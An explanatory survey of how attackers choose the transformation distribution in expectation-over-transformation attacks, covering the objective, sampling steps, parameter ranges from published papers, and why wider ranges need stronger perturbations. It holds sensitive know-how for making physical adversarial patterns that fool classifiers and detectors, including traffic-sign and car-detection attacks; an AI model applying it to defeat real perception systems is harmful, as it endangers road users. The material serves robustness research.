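# Choosing the transformation distribution in expectation-over-transformation attacks

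## What is expectation over transformation, and what has to be chosen?

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is a method for making images, printed patterns and objects that fool a computer vision model from many viewpoints instead of one. The attacker simulates changes such as rotation, distance and lighting, and optimises the pattern for its average effect across all of them. Athalye and Sutskever (2017) introduced the method in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), a paper on physical attacks against face recognition, describes it as the standard pipeline for attacks that have to work on real objects. Before optimising, the attacker has to choose which changes to simulate and how often each should occur. This choice, called the transformation distribution, strongly affects whether the finished object works in front of a camera.

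An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong but a person still recognises it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates targeted attacks, where the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance, from untargeted ones, where any wrong answer will do. The alteration is called the perturbation, and the perturbation budget limits its size under a chosen measure of distance. The most common measure is the $\ell_\infty$ distance, the largest change to any single colour value, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The $\ell_2$ distance is the square root of the summed squared changes, which lets a few pixels change a lot if the rest stay the same. An adversarial patch is instead limited to one region of the scene, where it can look like anything.

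Most of these attacks are white-box: the attacker knows the model and can compute its gradients. The gradient gives the direction to change each pixel that would most raise the probability of the wrong answer. Projected gradient descent repeatedly moves the image a small step along the gradient, then clips any pixel that has left the budget back to the edge of it. Athalye's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples* runs this loop a hundred times on a photograph of a cat, with a budget of 2/255, to attack Inception v3, a network that sorts pictures into a thousand categories. The result looks like the same cat, but the network classifies it as "guacamole" with high probability. The attack no longer works when the image is rotated by 22.5 degrees.

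### Why perturbations for one fixed image broke

That fragility was already familiar by 2017. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, printed adversarial images, photographed the pages with a phone and fed the photographs to Inception v3. Of the images that fooled the network as files, they measured the share that it classified correctly after printing and photographing, which they called the destruction rate. One set of tests used a perturbation budget of 16/255 and only images that had fooled the network confidently as files. The simplest attack, a single step along the sign of the gradient, had a destruction rate of 5.1%. Repeating the step in small increments raised the rate to 60%, and a targeted version, aimed at the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, had a rate of 87.5%.

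The more carefully optimised perturbations were therefore less likely to survive being photographed. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to subtle co-adaptation, meaning that the iterative attacks reach high confidence through exact arrangements of pixel values, which a photograph disrupts. In simulations, shifts of brightness and contrast undid fewer than 20% of even the most fragile adversarial images, whereas blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80 to 90% of those from the iterative attacks, which suggests that these three do more of the damage.

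Moving the image did similar harm to attacks. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, cropped adversarial pictures to the object they contained. On AlexNet, an early image classifier, this raised top-5 accuracy (how often the true label is among the network's five highest-ranked) from 0.5% to 78.0%, compared with 78.4% for untouched images. When they made the perturbation for the cropped picture instead, accuracy fell below 2% on that exact crop but returned to 77% once they shifted the crop a little. They hypothesized that training on objects at many positions and sizes makes a network tolerant of moved objects, but that this tolerance does not extend to perturbations, which look nothing like objects. The size of the effect should be discounted somewhat, because these were the smallest perturbations that would fool each network, so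 even a slight weakening could make them fail. With perturbations of a fixed size, still close to invisible, cropping recovered 30 to 40 percentage points.

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) printed perturbed stop signs and photographed them for YOLO, a network that finds and labels objects in a scene. For the iterative attack, the destruction rate was 32% from 0.5 metres and 86% from 1.5 metres. They argued that a car approaching a sign sees it from many distances, so a simple majority vote over the video frames would correct the error. These figures are somewhat unreliable, because YOLO found only 28% of the *unperturbed* printed signs at the longer distance, and Lu and colleagues conceded that their attack on the detector wasted effort on irrelevant outputs. In a more telling side result, a coarser perturbation made against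 a traffic-sign classifier worked better from far away than from close up, with the destruction rate falling from 70% to 22%. So greater distance did not always weaken the attack, and each pattern had a distance at which it worked best. They ended by asking whether anyone could construct examples that stay adversarial under most viewing conditions.

Athalye (2017) responded within about a week in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post on OpenAI's website. He agreed about the fragility, showing that enlarging an ordinary adversarial image of a cat by a factor of 1.002 was enough to make "tabby cat" the top prediction again. But all these perturbations had been optimised for only one fixed view.

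### The objective

EOT changes what the optimiser maximises. In the published version of the method, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, look for the altered image $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid t(x'))\big] \;-\; \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x)) \rVert_2\big]$$

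Here $x$ is the original image and $\hat{y}$ is the attacker's target class. $T$ is the transformation distribution, and $t$ is one transformation drawn from it, such as "turn by 12 degrees and darken slightly". $P(\hat{y} \mid t(x'))$ is the probability the model gives the target class for the transformed image, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over transformations, weighted by their probability under $T$. The second half of the formula penalizes visible change, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the pattern fainter by increasing the weight of that penalty. The 2017 version used a hard $\ell_\infty$ limit on the difference between $x'$ and $x$ instead of a penalty.

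The logarithm makes the objective penalize isolated failures heavily. Suppose a pattern gives the wanted class a probability of 0.9 under nine of ten equally likely transformations and 0.001 under the tenth. Its average log-probability is about −0.79, which is worse than the −0.69 of a pattern that gives 0.5 under all ten. The objective is still an average, though, so a view that makes up 1% of $T$ has a weight of only 1%.

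Distance is measured after the transformation because a camera or a passer-by sees $t(x')$, the object turned, shrunk, lit and partly out of sight, and never $x'$ itself. When $x'$ is the paint on a three-dimensional object, the difference between two flat sheets of texture is a poor guide to how different the objects look from any given side. $T$ therefore enters the formula twice. A distribution full of dim views shrinks the measured difference, so the same $\lambda$ allows a stronger pattern.

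LAB is a colour space with one axis for lightness and two for colour (green to red, blue to yellow). Its designers chose the axes so that the straight-line distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to a person. By contrast, equal steps in red, green and blue values can be obvious in one part of the range and invisible in another.

### One step of the optimisation

Nobody can compute the average over every possible rotation and brightness, so the attacker estimates it. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, which means that a handful of random draws gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the right direction. One step goes like this:

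1. Draw several transformations from $T$. Athalye's guide draws ten rotations, each between −45 and 45 degrees.
2. Apply each of them to the current image.
3. Run the model on every transformed copy and compute the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the wanted class (plus the distance penalty, in the 2018 version).
4. Average the losses and trace the gradient back through each transformation to the pixels of the untransformed image.
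5. Move the image a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss.
6. Clip. With a hard budget, this pulls every pixel back inside it. With the penalty, clipping only keeps colours within the range a pixel can hold.

The attacker then discards the draws and makes new ones. In the guide, 300 such steps with a budget of 8/255 (four times that of the fragile cat) produce an image that the classifier still labels "guacamole" across the whole range of rotation.

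Step 4 requires transformations with usable gradients. Rotation and scaling have them because each output pixel is a weighted mix of input pixels. An attacker who wants to simulate JPEG compression has to replace its rounding step with a smooth approximation, since rounding has no usable gradient.

Drawing new transformations at every step helps the attack work across the whole distribution. Athalye and Sutskever compared three ways of making a cat image that Inception v3 would classify as "oil filter" at any zoom from 1x to 5x. Plain projected gradient descent produced an image that worked only at 1x. Optimising against five fixed zooms (1x, 2x, 3x, 4x and 5x) produced one that worked at those zooms but failed between them. The optimiser had, in effect, overfitted to the five fixed views, just as earlier attacks had overfitted to one. Only drawing a new zoom from the whole interval at each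 step produced an image that worked throughout the range.

The same loop handles solid objects. Let $x$ be the texture, written as one long list of colour values, and fix the object's pose, the camera and the background. Every pixel in the rendered picture then either shows a spot on the object, in which case its colour is a weighted mix of a few neighbouring texture values, or it shows background. A pixel that lands halfway between two texture values takes half of each. Collect all those weights in a matrix $M$, with rows of zeros for background pixels, and put the background colours in a vector $b$. The whole rendering is then

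$$t(x) = Mx + b$$

which is about as simple as a transformation can be. Its gradient with respect to the texture is just $M$ transposed, so the attacker needs no derivative of the pose or the geometry, only a fresh $M$ for each pose drawn. Simple lighting fits in as well: brightening by a factor $a$ and adding a constant $c$ gives $aMx + (ab + c)$, still linear in $x$. The formula also makes the argument about distance concrete. The background cancels out of $t(x') - t(x)$, as does every part of the texture that faces away from the camera, and what remains is the change somebody could see from there.

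### The version for patches

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, adapted the objective to a sticker that should work in any scene:

$$\arg\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, \mathbb{E}_{l \sim L}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X}\big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

The operator $A$ transforms the patch $p$ by $t$ and pastes it into the image $x$ at location $l$. The average now runs over a set of background images $X$ and a distribution of locations $L$ as well as over $T$, so the attacker has three distributions to choose. Brown and colleagues use no distance penalty because they were not trying to hide the patch. For a disguised patch, they add a limit on its distance from an innocent-looking starting design. In their demonstration, VGG16, another image classifier, labeled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the printed sticker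 was placed beside the banana, it changed the label to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

In this formula, $t$ acts only on the patch. That suits rotation and size, but light and weather affect the whole scene. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) therefore applies geometric changes to the patch before pasting it and weather effects to the whole image afterwards.

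### Four decisions inside "choosing T"

Papers tend to report $T$ as a short table of parameters with a minimum and a maximum for each. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), on traffic signs, is typical. It uses rotation between −15 and 15 degrees, scaling between 0.9 and 1.1, and similar intervals for brightness and contrast, and draws each value uniformly and independently. This involves four decisions, each of which can be wrong independently of the others: which transformations to include, what range to give each one, how to distribute values within that range, and whether to draw the parameters independently.

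**The transformation family** is the list of kinds of change used in the optimisation. The optimisation doesn't account for kinds of change missing from the list, and widening the ranges of the other parameters doesn't make up for them. The aerial study includes snow, rain, fog and an autumn colour shift, all of which the traffic-sign study omits. A family can also be too simple to match the real effects it imitates. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, found that pasting a flat, geometrically warped patch into pictures predicted about 60% success for close, steeply angled views in which the real printed patch almost never worked.

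**The ranges** are the intervals from which the parameters are drawn. Some researchers base them on where the attack will be used. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) derives perspective changes of up to 35 degrees in either direction from the position of traffic signs in Europe, which stand to the right of the road and about two metres up. It also cautions against overly complex transformations because they make it hard for the optimisation to converge.

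**The probabilities within the ranges** get much less attention. The usual default is uniform, which rarely matches what a camera sees. Suppose a car films a sign at a steady frame rate while driving towards it at constant speed, from 25 metres away to 5 metres away. The sign grows fivefold in the picture, so a zoom range of 1 to 5 is correct. Half the frames come from beyond 15 metres, where the sign is less than 1.7 times its starting size, but a uniform draw of the zoom puts only a sixth of its samples there. Most of the optimiser's samples therefore come from the last few metres, even though the transformation family and range are both correct. Discrete choices raise the same issue. The aerial study picks one of seven cases for each image, and if all seven are equally likely, snow counts as much as an unaltered picture.

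**Independence** concerns whether each parameter is drawn separately or jointly with the others. Separate draws are easy to code, but distance and angle are related on a road. For example, a sign three metres to the side of the camera's path appears at about 6 degrees from 30 metres away and at about 31 degrees from five. Drawing the two separately produces steep views from far away that never occur on this road, and the pattern is optimised for them too. Separate draws also make joint extremes rare. With four parameters, the chance that all of them fall in the outermost tenth of their ranges at once is one in ten thousand, so the optimisation rarely includes these combinations, even though the table of ranges appears to cover them. The seven weather cases, by contrast, are mutually exclusive. Each image gets exactly one, so the optimisation never includes rain in the dark.

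The deployment distribution is the set of conditions under which a real camera will see the object. If it differs from the chosen distribution in any of the four choices, there is a mismatch, and EOT offers no protection against it. Athalye and colleagues state that the method gives no guarantees for views outside the chosen distribution, and suggest modeling the real conditions more precisely if stronger assurance is needed. Even inside the distribution, the guarantee applies only to an average. Brown and colleagues, who printed their toaster sticker in an appendix for readers to cut out, advised keeping it within 20 degrees of upright.

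## Which transformations and ranges do researchers use?

Most physical attacks combine image filters, which alter brightness or contrast, with affine transformations, which rotate, stretch, slant or shift a flat picture while keeping parallel lines parallel. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (Răduţoiu, Sperl and colleagues, 2023) attributes this claim to the overview in *Assessing the Impact of Transformations on Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Sava, Schulze and colleagues, 2022). The ranges differ between papers much more than the types of transformation do, and only some papers give a reason for theirs.

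### The three original distributions

Athalye and colleagues published separate transformation distributions for flat images, 3D objects rendered on a computer and 3D-printed objects. In all three cases they attacked Inception v3 and picked target classes at random. In the table, colour values run from 0 to 1, and success is the share of views that the network classified as the target class.

| | Flat images | Rendered objects | Printed objects |
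|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | −22.5° to 22.5°, in-plane | any | any |
| Size | scale 0.9 to 1.4 | camera distance 2.5 to 3.0 | camera distance 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Position | anywhere within the frame | shift of −0.05 to 0.05 | shift of −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Background | not listed | plain colour, 0.1 to 1.0 | plain colour, 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Brightness, added | −0.05 to 0.05 | not listed | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Brightness, multiplied | not listed | not listed | 0.5 to 2.0 |
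| Error in each colour channel | not listed | not listed | added −0.15 to 0.15, multiplied 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.1 | not listed | 0 to 0.1 |
| Test | 1,000 images, 1,000 random transformations each | 200 pairs of object and target, 100 random views each | 100 photographs of each object |
| Success | 96.4% on average | 83.4% on average | turtle 82%, baseball 59% |

Average success fell from 96.4% to 83.4% between the attacks with small rotations and those with any rotation, but rotation may not be the only cause. The rendered attacks also used larger perturbations, and ten 3D models instead of photographs. Success varied much more among the rendered objects (a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points) than among the flat images (4.4 points), with a long tail of object and target pairs that had low success rates.

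The target was "rifle" for the printed turtle and "espresso" for the printed baseball. The network recognised the turtle correctly in only 2 of 100 photographs and the baseball in 10 of 100, so an attacker who wanted any error would count 98% and 90% as successes. When the network chose neither the correct class nor the target, it often chose something close to the target, such as "revolver" or "coffee". The photographer walked around the objects and moved them up and down, and Athalye and colleagues decline to call the resulting views random. The targeted success rates of 82% and 59% are averages over those views, whose distribution may differ from the one in the table.

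That distribution allows any rotation and a fourfold range of brightness, but the camera distance varies only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, which changes the object's apparent size by a factor of 1.2.

### Ranges in later work

The later papers study quite different attacks. *Invisible Perturbations* (2020) uses a flickering light that leaves stripes in the camera's picture. Răduţoiu and colleagues made patches against YOLOv3 and tested them with a row of three cameras, like those at the front of a self-driving car. *SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a patch whose effect changes when the attacker shines coloured light on it or puts an object such as a traffic cone nearby.

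| Work | Year | Simulated changes and ranges |
|---|---|---|
| *Invisible Perturbations* | 2020 | rotation 0° to 360°, horizontal and vertical flips, relative shift 0 to 0.7 |
| Răduţoiu and colleagues | 2023 | camera moved up to 35° sideways and 20° up or down, varying distance, brightness and contrast multiplied by 0.5 to 1.35, hue shifted by −0.5 to 0.5, motion blur, noise |
| Near-infrared attack on traffic signs | 2025 | perspective changes up to 35° in either direction |
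| Jiang and colleagues | 2025 | colour shifts and changes of intensity |
| *The Outline of Deception* | December 2025 | rotation −15° to 15°, scale 0.9 to 1.1, brightness multiplied by 0.8 to 1.2, contrast by 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Patches for aerial vehicle detection | 2026 | geometric changes to the patch, then one of seven weather or season cases for the whole image |

The degrees in this table measure different things. Răduţoiu and colleagues move a virtual camera around the object, so their 35° is an out-of-plane rotation that makes the patch look narrower. *The Outline of Deception* appears to rotate the finished picture in its own plane by up to 15°, which does not change the patch's proportions. The paper also uses 15° for its photographs of printed signs, but there the angle describes the camera's position. The simulated and tested ranges are numerically the same, but the simulation did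 not include a change of viewpoint.

Some transformations also go well beyond what a camera would capture. On the usual scale, where the whole colour circle has a length of 1, a hue shift of −0.5 to 0.5 covers every hue, so the patch has to work in green as well as in red. A flip produces a mirror image, which no change of viewpoint can do. Such transformations are common in training image classifiers, where more variety usually helps. The benefit is less clear for an attack with a limited perturbation, because the same perturbation has to work on those views too.

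### Reasons for the ranges

Among these papers, the near-infrared study justifies its choice most directly, because it calculated its 35 degrees from where European road signs stand. Răduţoiu and colleagues chose their filter ranges so that the patch's features would remain distinguishable. *Improving the Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator* (2021) instead justifies its test range, which limited the rotation of printed images to 15 degrees because printing and photographing them had already made the classifier much less accurate.

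One reason for limiting the range, the position of the road sign, reflects what a passing camera will see. The others, distinguishable features and an accurate classifier, make the experiment workable, but a range narrowed for those reasons can leave out conditions that occur on real roads.

In *SwitchPatch*, the attacker's goal limits the range of simulated colour shifts. One of its patches lets the detector recognise a stop sign normally until someone projects green light onto it, which makes the detector miss the sign. If the simulated colour shifts for the untriggered patch included that green, the optimiser would have to make the same image both detectable and undetectable. The range therefore has to stop short of the trigger colour, however much daylight varies on a real street.

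Athalye and colleagues give more justification for the kinds of transformation they include than for the ranges. They added colour errors because colours varied between their 3D prints, and they describe their model of rendering and photography as crude. *The Outline of Deception* gives no reason for its ranges, although it carefully explains several other settings. For example, its limit on the colour difference between patch and sign comes from a standard for how people perceive colour.

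Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) changed the form of the lighting transformation in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*. An earlier method simulated lighting by adding the same random number to the red, green and blue values. On a speed-limit sign, adding a positive number turns the black digits grey, but stronger light on a real sign leaves the black nearly black and brightens the white much more. Morgulis and colleagues therefore separated brightness from colour and multiplied only the brightness.

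Scaling only the brightness is clearly better than adding a constant. Morgulis and colleagues also prefer it to multiplying red, green and blue by the same factor, but that preference is harder to understand. Halving the light on a sign roughly halves all three values, whereas halving the brightness alone leaves the colour differences at full strength, so a dim red comes out too vivid. The choice probably mattered little for their attack, because they kept the perturbations almost entirely grey, and for grey the two methods give the same result. About 40% of the signs that they had screened on a television and then printed fooled a commercial car's sign reader. They report no comparison with the older lighting model, so it's hard to say how much the change contributed.

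### Which transformations make a difference

In simulations by Kurakin and colleagues, blur, noise and JPEG compression made far more adversarial images ineffective than changes in brightness and contrast did. Those changes made fewer than 5% of images ineffective for the single-step attack and for the basic iterative attack, which repeats that step without a target class.

The budget affects these rates, at least for printed photographs. Among images that the network had confidently misclassified before printing, reducing the budget from 16/255 to 2/255 raised the destruction rate of the single-step attack from 5.1% to 49.5%, and that of the basic iterative attack from 60% to 80.8%. For randomly chosen images, the basic iterative attack at 16/255 had a lower rate, 40.4%. Each figure is based on about a hundred images.

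Nobody had optimised those images against any transformation, so the rates show which transformations defeat an unprotected attack. They are a reason to include blur, noise and compression in the transformation family. *The Outline of Deception* lists none of these three, but simulates changes in brightness and contrast, which most of Kurakin's images survived. Its printed signs fooled the model they targeted in 78.3% of photographs. Success fell as the phone moved from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away, but changed little with the viewing angle. The experimenters cropped each photograph to the sign before classifying it, so distance mainly reduced detail, and they suspect that image quality caused the drop. Simulated blur might have helped, although the method already penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth patterns and may provide some of the same benefit.

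*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) provides more direct evidence by varying the transformations used during optimisation. The attacks targeted networks that label every pixel, and were optimised under one distribution of transformations and tested under another. Attacks optimised for one transformation did not always work under others, and transformations left out of the optimisation weakened them.

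Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Natural AE*, simulate distance, viewing angle, lighting and camera noise. Against the detectors Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, their full method succeeded at 58 to 82% of camera positions, depending on the sign and on whether the test was indoors or outdoors. For an ablation, they also printed three stop signs, one made with only the angle transformation, one with only lighting and one with only noise. They left out distance because earlier work had already shown that it helps. Example photographs show the detectors mistaking these three signs for a clock, a sports ball or a kite.

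Xue and colleagues conclude that the transformations are effective and necessary, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. They compare the signs with an unaltered stop sign, which never fooled either detector, rather than with a perturbed sign optimised without transformations, which would isolate the transformations' effect. If a sign made with lighting changes alone can fool a detector from some positions, that suggests the other transformations aren't strictly necessary there. The ablation also reports no success rates, so it can't be used to rank the three transformations.

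The same paper also gives some evidence about ranges. For one of the two signs made against Faster R-CNN, Xue and colleagues set the lighting parameter low, which they say suited it to dim conditions. That sign worked at 73% of positions indoors and 60% outdoors, while the other worked at 58% indoors and 80% outdoors. These results fit their explanation, but the signs also differed in other settings. The sign that did better indoors had the larger perturbation, which a camera could pick up more easily in poor light.

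Sava and colleagues studied the question more systematically, measuring attacks at several distances and angles. They found that some transformations were essential for every target class. These transformations also seemed to produce the shapes in the patch that resemble the target, but they were not enough on their own to make an attack robust. How much the other transformations helped depended on the situation, and some helped at long range but not close up. In an earlier thesis, *Robust Physical Attacks on Neural Networks*, Sava (2021) similarly concluded that the non-essential transformations control the position from which the attack works best. Testing at only one distance can therefore give a misleading picture of how useful a transformation is.

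This work did not produce a rule for choosing a combination in advance. Răduţoiu and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the 2022 study, report that it found no clear correlation between individual combinations and robustness, so they tried all of them. For ShapeShifter, an older attack that uses flat transformations, they always kept resizing and shifting, and switched seven others on or off: brightness, contrast, motion blur, noise, hue, rotation and shear. That gives $2^7 = 128$ combinations, and for each one they made a patch for each of four target classes.

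The researchers showed the patches on a screen 1, 1.5 and 2 metres from three cameras. A patch's score is the number of cameras fooled multiplied by the sum of the detection scores, so it can't exceed 9.

| Target class | Flat transformations, all patches | Flat transformations, best fifth | Rendered on 3D objects, all patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.30 | 6.69 | 4.59 |
| Car | 3.55 | 7.34 | 2.80 |
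| Stop sign | 0.42 | 1.91 | 1.82 |
| Traffic light | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.85 |

For "car", the best fifth of the patches scored about twice the average, with the same model and ranges. Not all of that gap is due to the transformations. Răduţoiu and colleagues picked the best patches after seeing the scores, and with only one patch per combination, some will have scored well by chance. The screen's distance may also explain part of the gap.

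The bottom row of the table is perhaps more informative. None of the 128 combinations gave a good traffic-light patch. Pasting the patch onto a virtual barrel, sign or billboard and moving a camera around it raised the average for traffic lights and stop signs but lowered it for cars. So the target class affects which family of transformations works, and transformations tuned for one target may not suit another.

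A more realistic family of transformations does not always help. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World: A Survey* (2023) describes a study of adversarial patches for object detectors in which the transformations included thin-plate splines, which bend an image as if it were printed on rubber. Adding them made the optimisation harder, and in some cases the patches performed worse both on digital images and in the physical world.

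### What uniform, independent sampling assumes

Athalye and colleagues draw every parameter separately and uniformly, apart from the Gaussian noise itself. *The Outline of Deception* does the same for its four parameters. A uniform draw makes equal intervals equally likely, so the result depends on how the parameter is expressed. For example, the brightness multiplier ranges from halving the light (0.5) to doubling it (2.0), but two thirds of that interval lies above 1, so two thirds of the draws brighten the object. Drawing the logarithm of the multiplier uniformly would make brightening and darkening equally common.

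Independent draws can also combine into a wider range than those listed in the table. The printed objects had a brightness multiplier of 0.5 to 2.0 and a separate multiplier of 0.7 to 1.3 for each colour channel. Together they can multiply a red value by 0.35 to 2.6 before any constant is added.

Colour error also makes simulated success rates harder to interpret. The printer introduces the error once, so every photograph of a given turtle shares it, whereas the optimisation draws a new error for each simulated view. This is a sensible way to prepare for a print whose colours aren't yet known, but a simulated success rate of 90% could then mean that every print works in 90% of views, or that 90% of prints work in every view and the rest never work. In the second case, someone who prints a single object has a 10% chance of getting one that never works.

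When two parameters are linked, as distance and blur are, sampling them independently produces unrealistic views. A distant sign looks smaller and less sharp. Suppose, to simplify, that distance alone determined the blur, and split both ranges at the midpoint. Real views would then be either close and sharp or distant and blurred. Independent uniform draws would put a quarter of the samples into each of the four combinations, so half of them would be views that never occur. Half of the simulated distant views would be too sharp, so the optimiser could rely on fine detail that a real camera would lose, and the simulated success rate at long range would be too high. Half of the close views would be too blurred, which would discourage fine detail where it would have worked.

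Xue and colleagues avoid this by drawing the image size first and then choosing a blur to match, with more blur for smaller images. In practice, size and blur are less closely linked, since a moving car or a badly focused lens can also blur a close sign. One could draw the blur from a range of values around the one predicted from the distance.

A 3D renderer automatically links some transformations, because the camera position determines both the patch's apparent size and its slant. Other transformations can remain unlinked. Răduţoiu and colleagues, for example, apply motion blur to the flat patch before placing it on the virtual object, so the randomly chosen amount of blur doesn't depend on the camera's distance.

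## Why does a wider range call for a larger or more visible perturbation?

Athalye and colleagues observed that a larger transformation distribution generally requires a larger perturbation. By their account, an image needs less alteration to survive rotation of up to 30 degrees than to survive rotation, shifting and rescaling together. They expected printing errors to have the same effect, and thought smaller perturbations would have been enough for the turtle and the baseball if they had used a more accurate 3D printer or a finer model of the colours it can produce. If so, an attacker who simulates more variation than will occur in front of the camera makes the pattern more visible than necessary, even when the attack works.

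They also describe a distribution that no perturbation can overcome, which sets every pixel to a random value between 0 and 1. The classifier then receives pure noise, whatever the attacker's image. The gradient with respect to that image is zero for every draw, so the optimiser has no direction to follow and allowing a larger perturbation doesn't help. Ordinary transformations can also make part of the pattern ineffective. With the full range of hue shifts that Răduţoiu and colleagues used, for example, an attacker has to rely on shapes and differences in brightness instead of particular colours.

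### A linear illustration

Between the extremes of one fixed view and pure noise, how large or visible the perturbation must be depends on how consistent the best direction to change each pixel is across views. The simplified calculation that follows treats the network as linear, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not predict the result for any real model.

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the target class's score under transformation $i$ with respect to the pixels of the untransformed image. A perturbation $\delta$ raises the score under that transformation by $g_i \cdot \delta$. Suppose there are $k$ transformations, all the gradients have length $G$, and every pair of gradients has cosine $r$. The cosine is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The attacker wants to raise the score by at least $c$ under every transformation, with the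 smallest possible $\ell_2$ norm of $\delta$.

With one view, the best choice is to move straight along the gradient, which takes a perturbation of length $c/G$. With $k$ views, the average gradient $\bar g$ determines the cost. Its squared length is

$$\lVert \bar g \rVert^2 = \frac{kG^2 + k(k-1)\,rG^2}{k^2} = G^2\,\frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}$$

If every view gains at least $c$, then so does the average, which means that $\bar g \cdot \delta \ge c$ and that $\delta$ can't be shorter than $c/\lVert \bar g \rVert$. A perturbation of exactly that length along $\bar g$ is enough, because by symmetry it raises the score equally in every view. Dividing this length by $c/G$ gives the factor by which the budget has to grow:

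$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}}$$

For nine transformations with perpendicular gradients ($r = 0$), the factor is 3. With a cosine of 0.25, it is $\sqrt{9/3}$, or about 1.73. If all nine gradients point the same way, the extra views need no additional budget. Even modest agreement limits the growth. A hundred views need ten times the budget of one view when the gradients are perpendicular, but only 1.97 times at a cosine of 0.25. At that cosine, the factor stays below 2 however many views are added.

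In this calculation, $k$ is best understood as the number of distinct views rather than the number of samples. Ten rotations between 11 and 12 degrees have almost the same gradient, so covering all ten takes hardly more perturbation than covering one. Drawing more samples from a fixed range doesn't make the task harder, but widening the range does if it adds views whose gradients are less aligned with the others.

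The cosine can also be negative. For nine views, a cosine of −0.125 makes the gradients add up to zero, so any perturbation that raises the score in one view lowers it in others, even though each view would be easy to attack by itself.

In real networks, unlike in this model, gradients change as the image changes, so a strong perturbation may create shapes that work from many views even if the gradients for the original image were nearly perpendicular. The cosines also differ between pairs of views, and some views have much larger gradients than others. The factor of 3 or 1.73 therefore can't be applied directly to a real attack.

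In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the conflict between gradients from different views. They designed paint to hide a simulated car from YOLOv3. They argue that similar viewpoints give redundant gradients, while different viewpoints can give gradients that cancel. Their method sorts the gradients in each batch by loss, starting with the view in which the attack is doing worst. It then removes the part of each later gradient that lies along the earlier ones, and averages what remains. This reduced the detector's average precision on the car from 11.75% to 8.63%. Average precision falls as the detector misses more cars or makes more false detections.

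They also dealt with a problem that the linear model leaves out. A distant car fills few pixels, so its gradient reaches only scattered points of the paint. Copying each point's gradient to its neighbours reduced average precision to 3.45%, and both methods together reduced it to 2.16%. Uneven coverage of the paint therefore seems to have mattered more than conflict between views. The car and the tested views stayed the same throughout, so part of the apparent need for a stronger pattern over a wide range may come from plain averaging.

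*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) measured gradient agreement directly, but for defences that pass each image through a diffusion model, an image generator that makes random choices. The EOT gradient had a mean correlation of only 0.17 with the best gradient for one particular set of those choices. In the linear model, the cosine between the average gradient and the gradient for a single view is one divided by the budget factor, so 0.17 would correspond to roughly six times the budget. That is probably an overestimate even for these defences, because averaging over a limited number of samples adds noise that lowers the correlation. Gradients for different camera views of a single object should agree better still, since neighbouring angles look alike.

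### The distances for flat images and 3D objects

The distances that Athalye and colleagues report fit their claim about larger distributions. The mean $\ell_2$ distance per pixel in LAB colour space was $5.6 \times 10^{-5}$ for the flat images and about 105 times as large, $5.9 \times 10^{-3}$, for the rendered objects, which had the wider range of rotation. The wider range may not explain all of this difference, because the experiments differed in several other ways.

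One experiment used photographs and the other used 3D models, and only the photographs had to withstand added noise. If "per pixel" means the distance divided by the number of pixels, resolution also affects the comparison. Changing each of $N$ pixels by the same amount $d$ gives an $\ell_2$ distance of $d\sqrt{N}$, and dividing by $N$ leaves $d/\sqrt{N}$. The same visible change therefore gives half the per-pixel distance in an image with four times as many pixels.

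The experiments also penalized visible change differently for flat images and 3D objects. For flat images, Athalye and colleagues used a single penalty weight, $\lambda$. For each pair of 3D object and target class, they tried four values and kept the example with the smallest $\lambda$ that still succeeded in more than 90% of a hundred new views. This rule is strange because a small $\lambda$ means a weak penalty, so taken literally, it selects the most visible of the successful textures. An attacker who wanted to hide the pattern would choose the largest $\lambda$ that worked. The wording may be a mistake, but if they did follow this rule, it inflated the distance for the 3D objects.

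The rendered objects' lower success rate works in the opposite direction, because matching the flat images' rate would probably have required even larger perturbations. A controlled comparison would use the same images and target classes, widen one range at a time, and look for the smallest perturbation that reaches a fixed success rate.

### What makes a patch visible

Most patches don't have to stay within a small norm, so an attacker who needs a stronger effect can make the patch larger, more opaque, higher in contrast or less natural-looking.

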